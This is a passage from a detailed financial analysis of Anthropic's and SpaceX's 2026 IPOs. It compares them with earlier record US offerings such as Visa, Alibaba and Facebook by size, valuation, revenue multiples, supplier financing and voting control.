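| Left for SpaceX before other expenses | about $85,749,999,880 |

The result is $120 short of $85.75 billion, so it rounds down to $85.7 billion. Legal and other costs would reduce it a little further, but the rounded figure would stay the same unless they exceeded about $100 million.

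SpaceX (2026) later called the same $85.7 billion "net proceeds", meaning the amount left after fees, in its second-quarter results. That fits the calculation and suggests that "gross" in the June announcement was a mistake.

The error spread to other figures. RTTNews' *SpaceX Raises Nearly $85 Bln As Underwriters Exercise IPO Overallotment Option* put the greenshoe at $10.7 billion, apparently by subtracting the base offering of $75 billion before fees from the total of $85.7 billion after fees. The greenshoe shares cost the banks $11.25 billion. The Motley Fool's total of $86.2 billion is the correct gross figure, rounded.

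Anthropic holds the record, having raised $7.3 billion more than SpaceX before fees. Using $85.7 billion as SpaceX's total would overstate that lead by about half a billion dollars but wouldn't change the ranking.

### How the record passed from Visa to Anthropic

Visa took the US record from Enel in March 2008. It has changed hands three times since then.

| Record holder | Base offering | Increase over previous record | How long it held the record |
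|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, 2008 | $17.9 billion | 9% | 6 years 6 months |
| Alibaba, 2014 | $21.8 billion | 22% | 11 years 9 months |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $75.0 billion | 245% | 5 months |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $81.3 billion | 8% | Current holder |

The order is the same for total offerings. General Motors would also have held the record, from November 2010 until Alibaba's IPO, if its preferred stock were counted, because its base offerings of common and preferred stock came to $20.1 billion.

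SpaceX's IPO accounted for most of the increase in the record. By the summer of 2025, Alibaba's record had stood long enough that it could seem permanent, and even in the busy market of 2021 the largest IPO was that of the electric carmaker Rivian, which raised $11.9 billion. In June 2026, Renaissance Capital's *All Time Largest U.S. IPOs* listed SpaceX first, $53 billion ahead of Alibaba in second. Anthropic then raised the record by $6.3 billion, about an eighth of SpaceX's lead over Alibaba.

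### Adjusting for inflation

A dollar in 1999 bought about twice as much as a dollar does now, so the rankings above favour recent offerings. To correct for this, we multiply each base offering by the ratio of the 2026 US consumer price index to the index in the month of the IPO. The index was 213.5 in March 2008, when Visa went public, and 324.8 in September 2025. Another year of inflation at about 3% would bring it to roughly 335. Visa's $17.9 billion is therefore worth about $28 billion in 2026 dollars ($17.9 billion × 335 ÷ 213.5).

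| Offering | Base offering at the time | Multiplier | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | $81.3 billion | 1.00 | $81.3 billion |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $75.0 billion | 1.00 | $75.0 billion |
| Enel, 1999 | $16.5 billion | 1.99 | $32.7 billion |
| Alibaba, 2014 | $21.8 billion | 1.41 | $30.6 billion |
| Visa, 2008 | $17.9 billion | 1.57 | $28.0 billion |
| Deutsche Telekom, 1996 | $13.0 billion | 2.11 | $27.5 billion |
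| SK Hynix, 2026 | $26.5 billion | 1.00 | $26.5 billion |
| General Motors, 2010 | $15.8 billion | 1.53 | $24.2 billion |
| Facebook, 2012 | $16.0 billion | 1.46 | $23.3 billion |
| AT&T Wireless, 2000 | $10.6 billion | 1.96 | $20.8 billion |
| Rivian, 2021 | $11.9 billion | 1.21 | $14.4 billion |

In real terms, Enel moves up to third and SK Hynix drops to seventh, but Anthropic and SpaceX remain first and second. Anthropic raised 2.5 times as much as Enel, and SpaceX 2.3 times as much. The assumption about 2026 inflation does not affect the top two places, because consumer prices would have had to more than double since September 2025 for Enel to catch up with SpaceX.

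Under the plan of 10 November, the IPO would also have raised far more than any before 2026, about twice Enel's adjusted figure. Anthropic needed the late increase only to pass SpaceX.

### Compared with the size of the stock market

Share prices have also risen much faster than consumer prices, and investors have far more money in stocks than they did in the 1990s. Dividing an IPO's base offering by the value of the whole US stock market shows roughly how much the market had to absorb. All US listed companies were worth about $19.9 trillion at the end of 2007, so Visa's $17.9 billion offering was 0.09% of the market.

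The market values below are approximate and come from the year-end closest to each IPO. The $75 trillion used for the 2026 offerings is an estimate based on a value of about $62 trillion at the end of 2024 and gains since then.

| Offering | Base offering | US stock market value | Share of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, 1996 | $13.0 billion | $8.5 trillion | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $81.3 billion | $75 trillion (estimate) | 0.11% |
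| Facebook, 2012 | $16.0 billion | $15.6 trillion | 0.10% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $75.0 billion | $75 trillion (estimate) | 0.10% |
| Enel, 1999 | $16.5 billion | $16.6 trillion | 0.10% |
| General Motors, 2010 | $15.8 billion | $17.3 trillion | 0.09% |
| Visa, 2008 | $17.9 billion | $19.9 trillion | 0.09% |
| Alibaba, 2014 | $21.8 billion | $26.3 trillion | 0.08% |
| AT&T Wireless, 2000 | $10.6 billion | $16.6 trillion | 0.06% |
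| SK Hynix, 2026 | $26.5 billion | $75 trillion (estimate) | 0.04% |
| Rivian, 2021 | $11.9 billion | $50 trillion | 0.02% |

As a share of the US stock market's value, the 2026 offerings are comparable to the earlier ones. Deutsche Telekom ranks first under any plausible estimate for 2026, because Anthropic could match it only if the market were worth about $53 trillion, well below its value two years earlier. The next six are too close to rank with confidence. For example, if the market was worth $85 trillion in November rather than $75 trillion, Anthropic's share would fall to just under 0.10%, slightly behind Facebook and Enel.

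Deutsche Telekom ranks first, but German investors bought most of its shares, so the American market absorbed only a small part of the offering. Much the same is true of Enel. Without those two, Anthropic is probably first, by a small margin over Facebook. To take a proportional share of Facebook's IPO in 2012, an investor with a typical portfolio of US stocks would have had to invest almost as large a fraction of it as for Anthropic's IPO in 2026.

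The 2026 offerings also came close together. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, raised $5.6 billion in May, and SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic had followed by mid-November. In about six months, the four raised $188 billion, or 0.25% of the market. Four companies raised a similar share at the end of the dot-com boom. Between November 1999 and April 2000, UPS, Enel, the German chipmaker Infineon and AT&T Wireless raised $37.8 billion, or 0.23% of a much smaller market.

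2026 does stand out when compared with other recent IPOs. According to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review*, 202 companies went public in the US in 2025 and raised a total of $44.0 billion. Anthropic's base offering raised nearly twice that. Together, Anthropic and SpaceX raised $156 billion, more than the $142.4 billion raised by all 397 US IPOs in 2021. The largest IPO normally raises a modest share of the year's total. Rivian's raised 8% of the total in 2021, and Uber's raised 17% in 2019. Even in 2023, when few companies went public, the chip designer Arm accounted for only a quarter.

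The stock market had grown large enough for offerings of this size well before 2026, but no company had tried one. This may be partly because companies can now raise very large sums without going public. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, three times what Alibaba raised in its IPO.

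## Company value, the share sold and the revenue behind it

SpaceX raised less money than Anthropic but was worth more at its IPO price. At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted (counting stock options and restricted stock) or $1.1 trillion undiluted. Alibaba was worth $168 billion, about a tenth as much as SpaceX.

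| Company | Shares counted | Value at IPO price | Base offering | Fraction sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 2026 | 13.1 billion (implied by the value) | $1.75 to $1.77 trillion | 555.6 million shares | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, 2026, fully diluted | 18 billion | $1.5 trillion | 980 million shares | 5.4% |
| Anthropic, 2026, undiluted | 13.2 billion | $1.1 trillion | 980 million shares | 7.4% |
| Alibaba, 2014, undiluted | 2.47 billion | $168 billion | 320.1 million shares | 13% |
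| Facebook, 2012, fully diluted | 2.74 billion | $104 billion | 421.2 million shares | 15% |
| Facebook, 2012, undiluted | 2.14 billion | $81 billion | 421.2 million shares | 20% |
| Visa, 2008, undiluted | 770 million (implied by the value) | $34 billion | 406 million shares | About half |

Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* reports that, under the plan of 10 November, Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares after the IPO and the private placement. The late increase raised the count to about 13.2 billion shares, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The count includes the Class N shares held mainly by business partners, which carry no general vote but have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. The special shares that give the founders and a trust their voting power have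 no claim on profits, so they add nothing to the company's value.

The fully diluted count includes almost 5 billion more shares, worth about $400 billion at the IPO price. The gap is larger than Facebook's, even as a percentage. An investor estimating one share's part of Anthropic's future profits should use the fully diluted count, because employees will eventually own many of the extra shares. A valuation based on this count slightly overstates what the company is worth, because people with options must pay the company for their shares.

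News reports usually give SpaceX's value without saying whether it is fully diluted, but SpaceX ranks above Anthropic either way. Space Daily's *In June 2026, behind SpaceX’s plan to sell 555.6 million shares* (2026) gives a more precise figure of $1.77 trillion. SpaceX was worth about 60% more than Anthropic on the same measure if that figure is undiluted, and 18% more if it is fully diluted.

Some other comparisons do depend on whether the value is diluted. The Al Jazeera explainer in Dominican Republic Post ranked Anthropic as the world's 12th-biggest company, just behind Tesla, using the diluted value of $1.5 trillion. Rankings of listed companies normally use undiluted values, and at $1.1 trillion Anthropic would have been well behind Tesla. The same article put the IPO value 55% above the $965 billion at which Anthropic raised money in May. That comparison is fairer, because private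 valuations usually count all potential shares. Even so, part of the increase was the cash that Anthropic raised in November. Excluding that cash, the company's value rose a little over 40%.

### How the smaller company raised more

The amount an IPO raises is the company's undiluted value multiplied by the fraction sold. Anthropic's undiluted value was about 62% of SpaceX's, but it sold a fraction 1.75 times as large, so its base offering was 8.5% larger. If SpaceX had also sold 7.4% of its shares, at $135 each, it would have raised about $131 billion.

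Both fractions were small compared with those in earlier large US IPOs, though Saudi Aramco, another very valuable company, sold only 1.5% of its shares in 2019. A company worth more than $1 trillion can raise a very large sum by selling a small part of its stock, so its owners have little reason to give up more. Visa sold the largest fraction in the table because the banks that owned it wanted to turn much of their stake into cash.

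Selling only a small fraction of a company's shares can raise their price because investors disagree about what the company is worth. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. A few enthusiastic investors would buy 50 of them at $20 each, but to sell 500 the company would have to lower the price to $10. The company therefore appears to be worth $20,000 if it sells 50 shares and $10,000 if it sells 500, although the business is the same. Sceptics could correct the price by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, but shares are hard to borrow when few are available.

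In an extreme case in March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld computer business, in an IPO. 3Com kept the other 95% and planned to give it to its own shareholders, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $142, but it closed at about $82. The economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler later attributed the gap to the difficulty of selling Palm short. Investors who wanted Palm were competing for a small number of shares, and the price they paid was used to value the whole company.

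Anthropic's IPO was not nearly as short of shares, and there were plenty for buyers who wanted only a small position. But the price of the traded shares still sets the value of all the others. When that price moves by $1, the IPO shares gain or lose just under $1 billion, and the whole company gains or loses about $13 billion.

The number of shares available to trade can also grow suddenly. *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports that as many as 797.6 million SpaceX shares become free to sell on 8 December. That is a quarter more than SpaceX sold in its IPO, including the greenshoe. Their owners may keep most of them, but a buyer has to allow for the chance that they won't.

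### Revenue, profit and loss

Anthropic had far more revenue than any of the earlier companies and was growing much faster. Alibaba and Facebook were solidly profitable when they went public, while Anthropic and SpaceX were losing money.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | More than 12-fold | Operating loss of $567 million, net loss of $23.3 billion |
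| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | About 13-fold | Operating loss of $1.3 billion, net loss of $104 billion |
| SpaceX | Latest full year before IPO | About $18.6 billion | – | Net loss |
| Alibaba | Year to March 2014 | $8.4 billion | 52% | Net profit of $3.8 billion |
| Facebook | 2011 | $3.7 billion | 88% | Net profit of $1.0 billion |
| Visa | Year to September 2007 | $5.2 billion | About 20% (US business) | Net loss of $0.9 billion |

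Visa's loss came from money it set aside for lawsuits. In the last three months of 2007, shortly before its IPO, Visa made a profit of $424 million.

Anthropic made an operating loss, which is measured before financing and taxes, of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on two items, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

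The $5.0 billion is harder to exclude as an unusual cost. Anthropic needed that capacity to serve its customers and train its models, and would have paid for it under any contract. Only the extra cost of renting at short notice was unusual, and Anthropic could face it again if demand keeps growing faster than planned.

The net loss was much larger because Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 and the lender can exchange the loan for 10 shares, each worth $10. If the share price rises to $50, those 10 shares are worth $500, so the company's accounts show $500 owed instead of $100. The extra $400 counts as a loss, although no money has left the company. If the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears.

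This happened at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's first-half loss of about $80 billion to the rising value of its stock, and notes that cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The accounting loss did reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company because the noteholders received shares at prices well below their current value. But it shows almost nothing about whether selling access to Claude is profitable, and the operating result is a better guide to that.

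### $900 billion of commitments

By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The total was $900.9 billion a week later, in the filing that set its price range. The contracts run for up to about 20 years. The commitment to Google's cloud business alone was $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion in the first public filing, on 26 October.

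The total is about 11 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which had reached $81 billion by the end of October, but the timing matters more. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from 30 September (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That is close to a year's revenue at October's rate, and Anthropic also has to pay its employees and other costs.

The IPO and the private placement gave Anthropic about $117 billion after fees, enough to cover that first year of commitments with about $46 billion left over. It intends to use the money for general corporate purposes, including computing and infrastructure. That wording allows almost any use, but much of the money will almost certainly go toward the contracts.

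About $105 billion of the money Anthropic raised had not been promised before. Google and the chipmaker AMD paid another $12.5 billion for shares, but they had already promised Anthropic financing under certain conditions, and the purchases reduce what they still owe by the same amount. Anthropic no longer has to meet those conditions to get the $12.5 billion.

Anthropic was not short of cash before the IPO. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand in the October filing. That and the IPO proceeds would cover a little over a quarter of the commitments, and customers or further investors would have to provide the rest. Anthropic therefore sold shares mainly to pay for growth. Visa, by contrast, spent $13.4 billion, most of what it raised, on buying back shares from its member banks, and set aside another $3 billion for lawsuits.

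### Price compared with revenue

Investors often compare companies by their price-to-revenue multiple, which is company value divided by annual revenue. Anthropic's multiple depends on which revenue figure they use. Dividing its $1.5 trillion value by run-rate revenue of $81 billion gives about 18.5. Multiplying third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion by four gives $67.8 billion a year and a multiple of about 22. The run rate is higher because sales were still rising at the end of the quarter. In October alone, they rose by $10 billion on an annual basis.

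Neither calculation uses a year of actual sales. *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026) gives revenue of more than $6.6 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees over the twelve months to September, or about $35 billion in total. That gives a multiple of 43. Anthropic's revenue in calendar 2025 was only about $4.5 billion, which would give a multiple above 300.

The table shows revenue for the latest financial year for the other companies and for the twelve months to September for Anthropic. The last column multiplies revenue in the latest quarter before the IPO by four.

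| Company and value | Multiple of a year's actual revenue | Multiple of latest quarter times four |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, $1.75 trillion | 94 | – |
| Anthropic, $1.5 trillion fully diluted | 43 | 22 |
| Anthropic, $1.1 trillion undiluted | 31 | 16 |
| Facebook, $104 billion fully diluted | 28 | 25 |
| Facebook, $81 billion undiluted | 22 | 19 |
| Alibaba, $168 billion undiluted | 20 | 16 |
| Visa, $34 billion undiluted | 6.5 | 5.7 |

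Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens Friday at 94 Times Sales* (2026) gives SpaceX's multiple, which is about twice Anthropic's on a year's actual revenue. Compared with the older companies, Anthropic looks expensive on a year's actual revenue but ordinary on the latest quarter's. Based on undiluted value and the latest quarter, investors paid about as much per dollar of revenue at Anthropic as they had at Alibaba.

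The columns differ so much for Anthropic because it was growing so fast that a year's actual revenue includes months when the company was much smaller. The second column is therefore more informative for Anthropic, provided that customers keep spending at the latest rate. Many pay according to how much they use Claude, and could cut back quickly.

The companies also differed in how much profit they made from each dollar of revenue. Alibaba kept about 45 cents. It earned fees and advertising revenue from online marketplaces where other businesses sold their goods, so it didn't have to buy most of the goods itself. Visa collects fees on payments over a network that already exists. Anthropic has to pay for computing power each time a customer uses Claude, and also to train its next model. Investors paying 16 times revenue were therefore buying an established profit at Alibaba and a chance of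 a larger one at Anthropic.

A company's value after an IPO includes the money it has just raised, which also complicates the comparison slightly. Anthropic's value is 18.5 times its run-rate revenue, and the $117 billion it raised accounts for about 1.4 of that 18.5.

Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, objects more broadly to multiples of this kind. He distinguishes pricing a company, which means judging what others will pay for it, from valuing it by the cash it will eventually produce. He expected investors to price Anthropic with "buzzy metrics" such as annualized run rates. Anthropic can be cheaper than SpaceX relative to its run rate, but both could still be overpriced.

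### What buyers had to believe

If Anthropic eventually trades at 25 times its annual profit, a common multiple for large technology companies, it would need to earn $60 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. If it kept 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, close to Facebook's margin in 2011, that would require $200 billion in annual revenue. Its run rate would pass that level by the end of October 2027 if it kept rising by $10 billion a month. An optimist can therefore justify the IPO price by assuming that the run rate keeps rising at October's pace for another year and that Anthropic becomes highly profitable.

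Customer spending was good evidence of demand. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much, so the growth cannot have come mainly from discounts to win new accounts.

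The valuation had also become easier to justify. In August, when some backers hoped for $2 trillion, Dina calculated that this would be 43 times Anthropic's last disclosed revenue. By November, revenue was much higher and the valuation was a quarter lower, so the comparable multiple had fallen to 18.5. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford told Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, that most of the value in AI would go to "whoever is at the frontier". If he is right, Anthropic needs to keep spending on computing to stay there and capture that value.

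Facebook's growth after its IPO offers some support for paying a high multiple. Its revenue was 11 times as high in 2017 as in 2011, even though growth slowed from 88% in 2011 to 37% in 2012, the year of the IPO, which seemed to confirm that the company had been overpriced. But Facebook started from less than $4 billion in annual revenue. The same increase from Anthropic's run rate would mean revenue of almost $900 billion a year, more than any company has ever had.

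For an investor to earn 10% a year for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion by the end of that period, even if it issued no more shares. At 25 times profit and the same 30% margin, it would need $97 billion of profit on $322 billion of revenue. Before Anthropic set its price range, Shao reported analysts saying that even at a valuation below $1.5 trillion, a lot would have to go right for investors to beat the market.

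The research firm New Constructs was far more negative, calling Anthropic the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and suggesting it might be worth only $144 billion, less than a tenth of its eventual IPO value (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). By the firm's calculation, Anthropic would have to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a value of $2 trillion. In proportion, $1.5 trillion would still require one and a half times those profits. The $144 billion estimate is hard to accept now that Anthropic has raised almost that much in cash, but the profit target fairly describes what a long-term buyer needs.

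The weakest assumption in the optimistic case is probably the 30% margin. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter even though its revenue was growing quickly. Its rivals can also force prices down. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, while Claude Fable received about 8%. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was trying to rely more on its own models. In a Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, because AI was costing more than they had budgeted.

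Falling prices would hurt Anthropic more than they would have hurt Alibaba or Visa, because Anthropic has already committed $900 billion to computing. A software company can usually cut its expansion plans if sales fall short, but Anthropic would still owe much of that money. The contracts secure the capacity it needs to grow as fast as buyers of its shares expected, but they would deepen its losses if it grew more slowly.

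## Who sold, who bought and who kept control

Almost all the money from Anthropic's IPO went to the company, and about 2% went to existing owners. SpaceX sold only new shares, so it received everything its buyers paid, less fees. In three of the older IPOs, more than half of the money went to existing owners.

| IPO | Total offering | Paid to the company | Paid to existing owners | Main sellers |
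|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | $93.5 billion | $91.6 billion | $2.0 billion | Probably its seven co-founders |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $86.25 billion | $86.25 billion | None | – |
| Alibaba, 2014 | $25.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $14.9 billion | Yahoo |
| Visa, 2008 | $19.7 billion | $19.7 billion | None directly | – |
| General Motors, 2010 | $18.1 billion | None | $18.1 billion | US Treasury |
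| Facebook, 2012 | $16.0 billion | $6.8 billion | $9.2 billion | Early investors, Mark Zuckerberg |

General Motors received none of the money from the common stock sold in its IPO. The US Treasury had taken a majority of the company in the 2009 rescue and used the sale to start recovering its money. It sold 412 million shares for $13.6 billion, which cut its stake from 61% to about a third. The other sellers were the Canadian government and a trust that pays for retired workers' health care.

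Yahoo, an early investor, sold more shares in Alibaba's IPO than any other shareholder. It sold 140 million shares for $9.5 billion, almost as much as Alibaba raised for itself. SoftBank, the largest shareholder, did not sell any shares.

Visa's owners received more than the table shows, because Visa spent most of the money it raised on buying back stock from its member banks. JPMorgan Chase, the largest of them, gained about $1.5 billion before tax and was also one of the two banks leading the IPO.

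In Facebook's IPO, the venture capital firm Accel sold 49 million shares for about $1.9 billion. Zuckerberg, the founder, sold 30 million for $1.1 billion, mostly to pay the tax on his stock options. Facebook and Anthropic both enlarged their offerings shortly before pricing, but all of Facebook's 84 million added shares came from existing owners. Facebook's increase should have worried buyers more than Anthropic's, because the people who knew Facebook best had decided to sell more of it at that price.

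The number of existing shares sold in Anthropic's IPO suggests that its seven co-founders sold equal amounts. Anthropic put the total at 23,648,646, which is exactly 3,378,378 shares for each co-founder. At $74, the middle of the price range, each founder's shares would have been worth almost exactly $250 million. *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (Blakeley, 2026) gives the same figure for the amount that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was reportedly set to sell. At the final price, each founder would have received about $280 million.

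Each founder owned about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, so each would have sold only about 1.4% of their holding. If the founders were the only sellers, Anthropic's employees and early investors sold nothing. They may be waiting until their lock-ups end, when they can sell on the open market.

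### The seven companies in the private placement

Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of stock in the private placement, and each makes or supplies something that Anthropic's computing depends on. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took the amounts and most of the business ties below from the final prospectus.

| Buyer | Paid | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Supplies cloud computing and AI chips |
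| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | Supplies AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Agreed in July 2026 to supply AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Is due at least $47.2 billion from Anthropic by June 2033 |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Is one of three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufactures chips for the companies that design them |

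The AMD agreement covers chips that would draw up to 2 gigawatts of electricity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). Micron and TSMC have less direct ties to Anthropic. Zinner counts only the other five companies as selling it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

The seven buyers paid the IPO price, but Anthropic netted slightly more per share from them because it paid the banks no fee on those shares, compared with about 56 cents a share in the base offering. The buyers received non-voting Class N shares and signed no lock-ups, though US securities law still limits how soon they can resell unregistered stock.

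Together the seven bought 2.4% of Anthropic. Google already had a large stake and now owns 13.4%. Amazon, the largest outside shareholder, took no part in the placement and owns 14.6%. It had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, $6.2 billion of which can convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Those shares were worth $152.8 billion at the IPO price.

An ownership cap stops Amazon from converting all its notes at once. Some of them converted into about 293 million shares at the IPO. If the rest had converted too, Amazon would have owned 23.6% of the company. Its shares are also Class N, so Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders have no say in ordinary votes, although together they own more than a quarter of the stock.

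### Suppliers that fund their customer

Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere Group, warned in October that the AI boom was being "financed in a loop" and that Anthropic's IPO would pass the loop on to ordinary investors (Gibson, 2026, *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial*).

Suppose a chipmaker buys $1 billion of a customer's stock, and the customer spends the $1 billion on chips. The chipmaker reports $1 billion more in sales, although it supplied the money for them. Investors may take those sales as evidence of strong demand for AI and pay more for both companies' shares. If demand then turns out weaker than they expected, the chipmaker loses sales at the same time as its stake in the customer loses value.

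Telephone equipment makers got into similar trouble around 2000. Lucent had agreed to provide about $8 billion of financing to its customers, many of them young companies building new networks. Several customers went bankrupt, and Lucent lost the money it had lent them and their future orders.

Share purchases by suppliers are also weak evidence that the price is fair. Nvidia could lose money on its Anthropic shares and still profit overall if Anthropic buys enough chips, while a pension fund gains only if the shares do well. The seven had committed fixed amounts in advance, so they gave Anthropic no reason to lower the share price.

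The best reply is that the $26 billion placement was small compared with Anthropic's other sources of money. At October's rate, customers would pay Anthropic that much in less than four months. The public offering raised three and a half times as much, mostly from investors with nothing to sell to Anthropic. Unlike Lucent's customers, who had to repay their loans, Anthropic does not have to repay its suppliers, because they bought shares. Anthropic could also have raised the $26 billion elsewhere, since investors ordered nearly $500 billion of stock in the IPO, even if they ordered much more than they wanted.

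The reply is convincing for the placement but less so for the suppliers' other financing. Broadcom has also offered to lend Anthropic money to pay its rent, which is much closer to what Lucent did. The notes would total $42 billion, about a third of the rent due over five years, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so each dollar borrowed would grow to $1.54 in five years.

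Google had $10 billion of conditional financing left to provide after the placement, according to Zinner. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets. That protects Google, but Anthropic could lose access to the money when its sales fall short and it needs cash most.

Contracts like these also give suppliers influence that their non-voting shares do not. The contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that the contracts don't show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

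Like Anthropic, Visa had owners that did business with it. They were banks that issued its cards and paid its fees. Visa used its IPO to buy out part of the banks' holdings, which loosened those ties, whereas Anthropic's IPO added to its ties with such owners.

### Institutions, individuals and directors

Institutions received most of the shares in the public offering. About 1,200 institutions placed orders, and more than half received nothing, according to 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg. In SpaceX's IPO, about a third of the investors who placed orders received no shares.

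The banks strongly favored American investors. Christophe Pouchoy, who manages a technology fund at the French firm La Financière de l'Echiquier, said the great majority of European investors got nothing.

Anthropic had considered reserving up to 20% of the IPO for individuals, Dina reported in October (*Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, 2026). The usual share is 5% to 10% (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Individuals ultimately received about 15% (第一财经, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026), or about $12 billion of the base offering.

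Individuals had ordered close to $100 billion of stock, so on average they received about 12 cents' worth for each dollar they ordered. Institutions received about 17 cents. But the individuals' shares were spread more widely. Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, said every customer who wanted Anthropic stock got at least one share.

A company may want individual investors because they often know and like its products and have fewer ways to push for a lower price. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Dina that their money was "less sensitive to price". An institution that thinks the price is too high can tell the banks during the roadshow, but an individual usually has to accept the price or not buy. Individuals therefore have reason to be careful.

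Dina reported at the start of the roadshow that Anthropic's directors and entities connected to them were also due to buy up to $303 million of shares. That is less than half a percent of the base offering and far less than the founders apparently sold, so insiders probably sold more stock than they bought.

### What public shareholders can decide

Buying a share usually brings a vote, but in most of these companies the public's votes could not change much.

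| Company at its IPO | Who had control | What public shareholders could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders have 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects four of seven directors | Almost nothing, unless the founders disagree among themselves |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes | Nothing in a general vote that Musk opposes |
| Facebook | Zuckerberg had about 56% of the votes | Nothing in a general vote that Zuckerberg opposed |
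| Alibaba | A partnership of managers nominated most of the board | Ordinary resolutions and the remaining directors |
| Visa | No controlling shareholder | Directors and most other matters |
| General Motors | No majority owner; the US Treasury kept about a third | Directors and most other matters, alongside the Treasury |

Anthropic has two centers of power. The first is a single Class F share, owned by a company that belongs to the seven founders, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Class A shares, the kind the public bought, together carry the other 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues. According to Lichtenberg, the prospectus warns that Class A owners "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

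If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's votes can then decide the result. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

The founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' majority in the general vote lets them choose the other three. The trustees choose their own successors, so shareholders have no say in who serves. At the IPO, one of the trust's five seats was empty, and the four trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

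The trust already had the right to elect four directors before the IPO. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common shareholders then elected two directors and private investors with preferred stock elected one. Those investors lost their separate seat when Anthropic went public.

On paper, the trust is a check that neither Musk nor Zuckerberg faced, because a majority of the board can replace the chief executive. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong that check is, because the trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which votes only on certain matters. The trust could therefore probably restrain the founders in an ordinary dispute, but not if most of the staff sided with them.

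Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, even a board that the trust controls must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets holders of at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if they think the directors have failed to strike that balance, though a shareholder who wanted profit put above everything else would have a weak case.

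Musk controls SpaceX because he and a small group of insiders hold shares with ten votes each, while the public bought shares with one. He has a claim to about 42% of SpaceX's profits but more than 80% of the votes, according to *The governance of dual class firms* (2026). Facebook used the same share structure.

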